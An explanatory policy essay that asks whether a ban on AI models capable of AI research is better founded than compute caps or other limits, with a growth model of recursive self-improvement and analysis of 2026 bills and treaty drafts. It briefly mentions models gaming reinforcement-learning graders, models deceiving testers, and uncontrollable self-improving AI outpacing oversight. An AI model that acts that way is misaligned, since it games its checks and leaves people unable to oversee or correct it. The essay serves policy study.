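# Banning AI Systems That Can Do AI Research: The Case for Targeting Research Ability, and Whether It Can Be Defined and Measured

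## Background: how AI helps to build AI, and which part of that help is recursive

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use AI systems to write training code, run experiments and analyse results, so these systems help build the models that will replace them. In 2026 members of the United States Congress began to propose laws against the extreme form of this practice, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement. One way to write such a law is to prohibit models whose AI research ability is too high. This ability is how well a model can do the work of improving AI systems, which includes choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing training code and judging results. In principle, the law would still allow a model that is very good at chemistry but poor at AI research. The appeal of this approach depends on distinguishing help that speeds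 up the next round of AI research from help that only improves one skill.

### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable models of their time, are large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run the network on data, measure how far its output is from the output they want, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which they usually count in basic arithmetic operations.

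The process starts with pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on a vast body of text and computer code, and often images, to predict each next fragment from the ones before it. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. A full-scale run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers make most of their decisions before it begins. They filter and mix the data, choose the network's internal layout, and decide how large the network should be for the compute they have. Much of this is guesswork, so they train many small networks to compare recipes and bet that the ranking will hold at full size. Meanwhile, engineers write the software that spreads the computation across the chips and keeps the run going when hardware fails.

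A pretrained network continues text and does little else reliably. In post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers collect examples of good answers and train the network on them. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then train the network towards the preferred kind. The hard part is deciding what counts as good and checking that making the model more polite or cautious has not made it less skilled.

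Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. A typical task might be to fix a broken function in a software project, with automatic tests as the grader. Researchers have to build many such tasks, set them at a useful difficulty, and close loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. The choice of tasks affects what the model becomes good at, so a developer who adds many tasks about training neural networks should expect the model to get better at training them.

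Throughout this work, researchers also evaluate the model by testing it on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring), looking for dangerous abilities, and reading through its failures to decide what the next model needs.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides the work of building AI into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The experiments mainly improve algorithmic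 efficiency, the amount of capability that a developer gets from a fixed amount of compute. By one simple measure in the same paper, the training time needed to match the pretraining performance of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

### Direct gains and recursive gains

A direct gain improves performance on some task without speeding up later AI research. For example, suppose a developer produces a model that is better than its predecessor at predicting protein structures, the three-dimensional shapes into which chains of amino acids fold. Biologists benefit at once, because finding such a shape in the laboratory can take months. But the developer's next model is no easier to build, because it needs the same compute and the same experiments.

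Now suppose the new model is better at designing training runs. It proposes better data mixtures and identifies unpromising experiments sooner. The developer uses it to help build the next model, which is finished sooner or is more capable for the same compute. If that model is also better at designing training runs, it helps even more with the one after it. This is a recursive gain, an improvement that makes later AI research faster or better and so helps produce further improvements.

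Each round of improvement may yield less than the one before, because the easy discoveries are made first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that improvements compound across development cycles only when the feedback is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Rapid progress can also occur without compounding, so speed alone is poor evidence that gains are recursive.

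Cunningham and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction. They call a capability "narrow" if it contributes to better algorithms and "broad" if it contributes to the wider economy, and in their diagram only narrow capability feeds back into research. The labels can mislead, since a "narrow" capability might include a good deal of programming and mathematics. They acknowledge that separating the two so cleanly is "a strong simplification".

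Many skills are useful both for AI research and for other work. A model that gets better at finding faults in large programs will repair a hospital's scheduling software and an AI developer's training code equally well. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Success is useful for AI research, but the skill is mostly making numerical code run fast, which is also useful for simulating weather or aircraft wings. The same improvement is a direct gain when a weather forecaster uses it for forecasting and a recursive gain when an AI developer uses it to build AI.

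Revenue also makes it hard to say which gains are recursive. If the protein model sells well, its developer can buy more compute, run more experiments and train a better successor. Cunningham and colleagues include this route in their analysis and regard it as already operating inside AI firms. But if any path back into AI research made a gain recursive, nearly every commercially useful gain would qualify, and the term would distinguish nothing. A workable definition therefore has to cover only gains that act through the research work itself. There is some justification for this limit, since Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly, but the facts do not require it.

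Some gains in research skill are recursive for only a short while. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small routine that does the heavy arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that, and can then help further only by improving other parts of training. So the difference between direct and recursive gains is a matter of degree, and the boundary can shift as one part of the work reaches its limit.

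### Recursive self-improvement, from Good's argument to the bills of 2026

The argument that AI could go on building better AI dates from a 1965 paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever (quoted in History of Information, *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so Good was not arguing for prohibition.

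Good's argument uses only one of the abilities in his definition, the ability to design better machines. A machine that designed AI systems better than people do would satisfy the step on which the explosion depends, even if it could not write a decent letter. The idea that a limit might single out research ability starts from this point. The step from better machines to an explosion is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something it cannot speed up, such as compute or human judgement.

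The name "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, with popularising it in writings of 2001 and 2008, and perhaps with coining it. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's paragraph and analyses how fast a mind improves when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. In its basic sense, the term means a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, but current usage varies a good deal. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and in June it wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, by which he meant AI's growing ability to build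 the next generation of AI. The two statements differ partly because AI had progressed in the meantime and partly because Amodei used a looser definition.

AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company reports collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified, but still falls well short of them at choosing which goals to pursue. People are also looking at the work less closely; Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed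 in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, thinks the same evidence shows a helpful tool rather than a great leap. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

Scientists called for a limit on self-improvement before any legislature considered one. In 2024, researchers at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, agreed that an AI system must not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and participation. Bodkin and colleagues quote the statement and point out that this requirement achieves little if the people approving the work no longer understand it.

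In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar described as aimed at recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The House bill mostly uses other criteria. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would pause development of systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, permanently ban AI that surpasses humans across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity, and restrict systems that could help to create such AI. A few days later, *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

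Milder proposals followed in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. Anthropic will begin with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the subject is likely to return in 2027.

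### The question in two parts

These proposals target different things, which raises the question of whether a ban limited to research ability is better founded in principle than a ban on AI assistance, computing power or general capability. Here, a rule is better founded if it restricts the source of the danger, and not merely something a regulator can easily count.

A ban on using AI in AI research would target the practice directly, but it would also cover the code-completion tools that programmers have used for years, and the capable model would still exist for anyone willing to break the rule. A compute limit can be stated as a number, but it treats a huge protein model the same as a huge research model, and more efficient algorithms let developers do more each year under any fixed limit. General capability is what a model's scores on many different tests have in common, and a ban at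 some level of it would stop medical uses along with all the others. Of the four possible targets, only research ability corresponds to Good's crucial step, and even that match is imperfect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* concludes that compounding need not begin at any particular level of model capability, because its onset depends on the structure of the whole development loop, including how long each cycle takes and how well improvements carry over into the next system. If that is right, two companies with equally able models could differ in whether their improvements compound.

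It is also unclear whether research ability can be measured separately from general capability. If the two rise and fall together, a limit on research ability is in effect a limit on general capability, and the chemist loses the model after all. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked the automation of AI research as a serious or primary risk, but respondents were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One objected that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that is the actual worry. For example, a limit based on a coding benchmark score would be easy to enforce but may have little to do with runaway progress. A limit on models "able to accelerate AI research" would describe the danger better, but a developer and a regulator could argue for years over whether a given model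 meets that description.

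## The case for targeting AI research ability

Few people who want to limit AI would limit only its research ability. Several do treat that ability as a separate danger, though, citing an argument about growth, which a simple model can quantify, and some more practical reasons.

### Who singles out this ability

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a plan called *A Narrow Path* in 2024. *A Narrow Path* starts from the premise that "we do not know how to control AI vastly more powerful than us." It concludes that governments should prevent anyone from building such a system for at least 20 years, and it sets four safety conditions for AI development in the meantime. One is that no AI may improve another AI. This condition makes most sense as protection for the rest of the plan. Even if inspectors watched every large data centre for two decades, a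 company whose models discovered much better algorithms could reach a dangerous level of capability with chips it already owned.

Representative Greg Casar made the bluntest call in Congress for a ban. In early November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, according to the magazine Reason. A day earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning a short bill that does little else, would be "a really important priority" in the new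 Congress and might win Republican support. He wanted the ban to last until people had better control of the situation.

In September Casar had described the target more exactly, saying that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which he named alongside the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Representative Ro Khanna plans to include a ban on recursive AI in a wider bill to regulate the industry. He justifies the ban by the risk of human extinction, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

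A company can single out the same ability without wanting a ban. Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress, which means roughly doubling the earlier pace, with AI as the plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already crossed this threshold, based on METR's findings and the text of the policy. Ajeya Cotra is a METR researcher but did not work on the assessment. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

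### Why research ability differs from other skills

The argument from returns builds on the distinction between direct and recursive gains. If a direct gain is like a deposit in a savings account, a recursive gain is more like a rise in the interest rate. A better AI researcher is a recursive gain because it lets a developer improve the next model faster in chemistry, hacking, persuasion and anything else the developer trains for.

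A legislator who accepts this has a reason to prefer a single ban on research ability, the source of new abilities, to separate bans on each dangerous ability. A law that lists dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens and breaking into computer networks, needs a test and a threshold for each one, and its drafters have to think of each in advance. A model that turns out to be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw stays legal until somebody amends the law. A limit on research ability requires less foresight because it slows the arrival of all new abilities, including those the drafters didn't think of.

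However, a ban on AI research ability would not address the abilities that models already have, and human researchers would keep producing new ones at their own pace. So the claim that a small prohibition covers many later dangers depends on how much sooner automated research would bring those dangers about.

### A simple model of the returns

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that AI progress could plausibly accelerate through better software alone, without more or better chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

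Let S stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and let E stand for all the research effort to date. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when E doubles. S therefore grows as E^r, and the total effort needed to reach a given efficiency grows as S^(1/r). If r is 1.2, a developer has to multiply total effort by 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, to double S. If r is 0.7, the multiple is about 2.69. Each doubling of S also takes that many times as much effort as the previous one, so research gets harder even when r is above 1.

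The outcome depends on who supplies the effort. Human researchers take longer over each doubling unless the company keeps hiring. Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research and the stock of chips stays the same. When S doubles, those chips can do twice as much AI research work, so the effort per month doubles as well. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort, at twice the speed, so it takes

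2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time. Below 1 they get longer. The table starts each case with a first doubling of six months.

| Doubling of S | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
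| 3rd | 4.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| 6th | 3.4 | 6.0 | 26.5 |
| All six | 27.5 | 36.0 | 85.8 |

With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. The first six doublings multiply efficiency by 64 in 27.5 months, and the next six multiply it by 64 again in under 14 months. If the doublings continued forever, they would take a finite total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, by which point efficiency would be infinite. Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop holding before then. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, therefore models how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits, along with the initial jump in speed when automation begins.

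Small changes in r change the total a great deal. With the same six-month start, the total is about 15 years if r is 1.05 and about 20 months if r is 2. So if returns are "above 1", a government might have over a decade to respond or less than two years.

With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before, so efficiency has doubled not quite five times after 55 months and there is no explosion. Automation still matters a great deal, because a human staff that never grew, starting from the same six-month doubling, would need about 20 years for six doublings at r = 1.2 and more than a century at r = 0.7. Real companies hire people and buy chips, so the real difference would be much smaller. Still, research ability can change the speed of progress even if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the speed also keeps rising without further outside help.

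### The assumption that carries the argument

The calculation assumes that r stays constant, compute is fixed, and AI does all of the research. A constant r is unlikely over a long period, because developers will presumably use up the easier ideas. But if r started at 1.2 and dropped below 1 after six doublings, the developer would still have made software 64 times more efficient. The assumption of a constant r therefore matters more for how far the process runs than for whether it starts.

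Holding compute fixed understates progress because it leaves out the chips that a successful developer would buy. It can also lead people to overestimate progress if they forget that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and that the number of experiments a developer can run may not grow as fast as the number of AI researchers.

The argument depends mostly on full automation, because that is what makes research effort double whenever software efficiency (S) doubles. Suppose instead that each doubling of S raised effort by only 41% (a factor of √2), because people still did part of the work or experiments waited for chips. Each doubling would then take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.2 this is 1.26, so progress would slow down even though r is above 1. It would accelerate only if r were above 2. Human work that can't be sped up sets an even firmer limit. If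 people had to do a tenth of the research at the old speed, the whole could go at most ten times faster, however good the models became.

The returns argument is strongest for a limit on models that can take over the whole research process, and weaker for a limit on models that only help with it. Casar's phrase "instead of humans" suggests the first kind of limit. According to METR, AI cannot yet take over the whole process. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the evaluators concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but think the pace could by default accelerate further.

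A supporter of the ban can answer that a tenfold speed-up would be dangerous even without an explosion, and that waiting for full automation means acting at the last possible moment. This answer has some merit, but it assumes that speed is dangerous, which the growth model does not show. In what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation, the measured acceleration implies superintelligence within a year if it compounds. If it doesn't compound, the same measurement means that Anthropic makes two years of progress in one, which is fast but far from an explosion.

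### Oversight, power and the burden on industry

People who favour a limit also worry that each round of automated research leaves less time to check the results. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the METR assessment, puts the argument this way: if AI takes over much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work, leaving less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build its successor.

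The growth model gives a rough idea of how quickly this could become a problem. METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, the ninth doubling would begin after about 33 months and take less than 11 weeks, so efficiency would double before a review of that length was finished. The comparison is loose because a doubling of efficiency is not the same as a new model, but it explains why supporters worry about oversight even when each model looks manageable.

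A longer review would not necessarily solve this. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, but then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR estimates that capabilities are improving about 2 times faster than in an earlier period, though it thinks the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI, as 80,000 Hours reports. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Because they can't easily see what a company does with a model capable of AI research, there is a case for limiting the ability itself and not only its use.

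Another worry is concentration of power. Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar's partner on the September bill, objected to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", and Casar warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", as Common Dreams reported. In the growth model, a small lead can turn into dominance without any new advantage if r is above 1, while followers tend to catch up if r is below 1. Suppose two companies have the same r of 1.2 and the same first doubling of six months, but one starts six months earlier. When the second company starts, the leader's software is twice as efficient. After 27.5 months it is a little over three times as efficient, and after 41 months nearly nine times. With r at 0.7, the leader's advantage instead shrinks from a factor of two to about 1.3 after 41 months.

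Secrecy may widen the gap. Anthropic said that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defends this, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster and make the risks worse. He may well be right, but a company that keeps its methods secret for safety reasons also keeps its lead. Banning the ability would remove this conflict within one country. It could also give the lead to a developer in another country, which may be why the September bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

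The remaining reason is that a limit on research ability should be easier to pass, because it would affect a few large developers and leave most uses of AI alone. Casar's hope of Republican votes for a skinny bill seems to rest on this. But the ban would be narrow only if it defined research ability narrowly. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which covers systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and sets penalties that include up to 20 years in prison. Reason objects that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate such research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are already developing.

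*A Narrow Path* met a related objection in 2024. Critics thought its rule against AI improving AI would be too unpopular to pass if strict and too weak to be useful if mild, and one pointed out that the rule seemed to cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT. Even a skinny bill would be politically difficult. In September, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", so the bill would need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A light burden makes a rule cheaper and easier to accept, but it isn't a reason to think the rule targets the right thing.

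### Why high returns are not enough

A high value of r makes research ability unusual but doesn't make it bad. Faster AI research would bring forward new medicines as well as new weapons. Someone who expects AI to do much more good than harm could accept the whole growth model and conclude that governments should pay for more automated research. This is close to the view of Good, who wanted the machine built early. The case for a ban therefore needs a premise about risk as well as high returns.

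*A Narrow Path* argues that AI far beyond human ability is dangerous however quickly it is developed, because nobody knows how to control it. If so, the ban should target AI above that level. AI research ability matters because it offers a quick way to build such AI, but human researchers could also build it, only later. A ban on research ability would then be a useful safeguard for a ban on superintelligence, but could not replace it.

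The other premise is that speed itself creates danger. McCandlish comes close to it when he writes that the acceleration of AI progress "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase", although he does not call for a ban. Under this premise, people could manage each new ability if they had time to test it, write rules for it and repair whatever it breaks, but not if the next one arrives before they finish. If checking a model takes some minimum time, however short, and r stays above 1, software efficiency will eventually double in less than that time. If r is below 1, the doublings lengthen, and overseers who fall behind at first have a chance to catch up. High returns combined with a minimum time for oversight therefore give a principled reason to target research ability, because it would cause the danger rather than merely accompany it.

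The value of r is disputed, and the minimum time for oversight might not be fixed, because the skills that speed up AI research also speed up AI safety research. A model that can design an experiment to improve a training run can probably design one to test whether another model deceives its testers. If oversight sped up at the same rate as AI development, the argument from speed would lose most of its force, and a ban on research ability would delay safeguards as well as dangerous systems.

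Supporters can reply that some checks are hard to speed up. A system's faults may appear only after months of ordinary use, and an official who approves a model needs time to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues complain that human approval means little once people no longer understand the work, which supports this reply. I think the reply is strong for checks that depend on human judgement and weaker for laboratory tests, which AI might well speed up a good deal.

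Even if the argument from speed succeeds, it does not address present dangers. A model that can already help someone make a pathogen would remain dangerous if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The sponsors of the September bill seem to accept this, since they also want to halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons and to have a new federal department supervise the removal of abilities such as conducting unauthorised cyberattacks.

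## The case for limiting computing power and research methods instead

A ban on AI research ability works only if someone can determine which models have it. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and work out how many operations they could perform in a month, but can't tell from outside how good the model running on them is at designing experiments. Some of the people most worried about superintelligence would therefore cap the compute that developers may use for training and restrict research into using compute more efficiently.

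Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they write that they would prefer to limit training according to the abilities of the finished system. They fall back on limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do before its developer trains it. In principle, they are close to the supporters of an ability limit, but the two groups disagree about what a government could enforce, and how early.

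A test of research ability comes late because it can be run only once a model exists. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a cluster of a few chips can run it afterward. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so anyone can copy them, and a government that deleted a dangerous model might never convince a rival that no copy remained. Barnett thinks this matters most for models that can automate AI research, because they could improve algorithms quickly without another large training run.

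Proposals for a compute cap go back at least to 2023. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) defended a cap because every kind of AI needs computing power, whatever its data or algorithms, but conceded that efficiency gains could make the cap unworkable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) provided for lowering the thresholds as algorithms improved. The newer drafts also restrict the research that would make the thresholds obsolete.

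### The two treaty drafts

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a model treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The November 2025 agreement by Scher and colleagues follows the same plan with some important changes.

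Both drafts prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ operations. They also prohibit more than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model, because many capable models are already public and nobody can recall them. Developers must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and accept monitoring. Smaller runs are not subject to oversight.

The proposed ceiling is deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at ten times that level.

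To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use would then show whether the owners were training new models or only running existing ones. The supply of new chips is fairly easy to watch, because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, on machines that only ASML produces.

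Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s with the training limits in mind. At realistic settings, an undeclared cluster of that size could perform 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring starts, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

### Article VIII

Compute limits alone would leave developers free to get more out of each operation, so both drafts add limits on research. In the website's version, Article VIII begins by listing five classes of restricted research:

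1. improvements to the methods for creating frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
2. ways of training a model across scattered machines, or on consumer hardware;
3. research into kinds of AI other than machine learning;
4. advances in the manufacture of AI chips or their components;
5. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

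The first class covers most of what AI companies call research, since the treaty's definition of methods includes network layouts, training algorithms and the selection of data. It leaves out techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as better prompting. The second and fourth protect the inspectors' ability to find chips, and the third addresses the possibility that another approach to AI needs few chips.

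The next step is to sort the restricted work into two groups. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available for international review. They would have to prohibit "banned" research and stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it. Article VIII gives no criterion for sorting the work and leaves the decision to a Research Controls division in a new international agency, to which every member country would send a representative. The division could also redefine the two groups and move the line between them.

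The head of the agency could change the boundaries at once if delay would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it. In the website's version, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If they cannot agree within 24 hours, a majority decides. Scher and colleagues replace this with a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. That makes the agreement easier for the two leading powers to accept, because neither could be outvoted on rules for its laboratories. But either could block a tighter limit that the other thought urgent.

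The November version is narrower in other ways too. It restricts only research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling. It restricts improvements to general training methods if they would "significantly increase" capability or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. Suppose a researcher finds a change that cuts the compute needed for a frontier model by 5%. The website's version would restrict this research, but the November version probably would not, since 5% is not a dramatic reduction. Yet twenty such changes in succession would cut the compute by almost two thirds, roughly a year of progress at the historical rate. The website's wider wording would cover all of them, but it would also restrict nearly everyone who works on making AI cheaper.

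Both versions apply regardless of who does the research. Each government has to prevent banned research by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so a company whose model designed a better training algorithm would be in the same position as one whose staff designed it themselves. Unlike a ban on research ability, Article VIII would allow a model that could do excellent AI research, provided nobody used it for that, and would forbid a human team from designing the same algorithm without AI.

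Enforcement methods do, however, depend on whether people or AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, checking where they are employed, and placing auditors inside organisations whose projects resemble restricted research. They think this is feasible because perhaps 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies, and only a few hundred may be critical to progress at the frontier. Barnett accepts that such checks would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves, since a company could run thousands of copies of a model without hiring anyone who could be interviewed.

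### How quickly a fixed cap weakens

Suppose a law fixes the cap at 10²⁵ operations and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g every year. After t years, a developer who stays within the cap can build a system that would take gᵗ × 10²⁵ operations today. That figure reaches ten times the cap after ln 10 ÷ ln g years.

| Efficiency growth per year | Time until 10²⁵ operations buy what 10²⁶ buy today | What 10²⁵ operations buy after two years, in today's terms |
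|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |

To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, a regulator would have to divide it by g every year. If g is 3, the cap would have to be below 4 × 10²³ after three years.

An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s takes two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. Once efficiency has risen a hundredfold, the same cluster can achieve the same result with 10²² operations, in about a week. Efficiency would rise that much in 4.2 years if it tripled every year, or in 2.6 years if it grew sixfold every year. Inspectors would then have to search for much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, but say the search may become quite difficult below 100 chips.

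The usual estimate, based on past models, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, but the estimates Barnett collects range from 3 to 60. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A regulator who lowered the cap each year at the usual estimated rate could fall nearly two years behind after a single advance like this.

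Part of the uncertainty comes from how researchers measure efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually cannot observe it directly, so they subtract the growth in capability that compute would explain from the total and attribute the remainder to better algorithms. This usually assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same proportion at every scale. The main estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rest on that assumption, and the paper leaves a direct test of it for future work.

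Developers under a fixed compute cap may well gain less from better algorithms than frontier developers do. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), developers who kept increasing their compute saw gains from algorithms in the tens of thousands of times, while small developers gained about as much from algorithms as from better hardware. If that is right, estimates based on frontier models overstate how quickly a fixed cap weakens, because many of the improvements help only at scales that capped developers would not reach.

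Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this idea. In their model, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Capability equals A × T until A reaches T, and then stays at T². With T fixed at 10, capability could not exceed 100, however good the algorithms became. A cap on training compute would then limit capability even if AI took over the research.

They also suggest another explanation for the same evidence, which is that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scales because their employers kept buying more chips. Under a compute cap, the same people would look for methods that suit small runs, and might find them. The evidence can't show which explanation is right, because it comes from years when the leading developers always expected to have more compute the next year.

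### What each limit leaves free

If governments cap training compute but not research ability, algorithms keep improving, and AI systems can do more and more of the work. Researchers have found ways to raise performance without extra compute, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that such gains would continue even if the world's compute froze. Eth and Davidson already assume a fixed stock of chips in their model of the software intelligence explosion, so a cap on training would not by itself rule that explosion out. It might even leave more room for one, because a cap on the size of training runs doesn't limit how many chips a company owns, and the company could use the rest to run AI researchers. Inspectors would have a good chance of catching an illegal training run, because it needs many chips and a lot of power, but they would have no reason to stop the improvement of algorithms,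 which would be legal.

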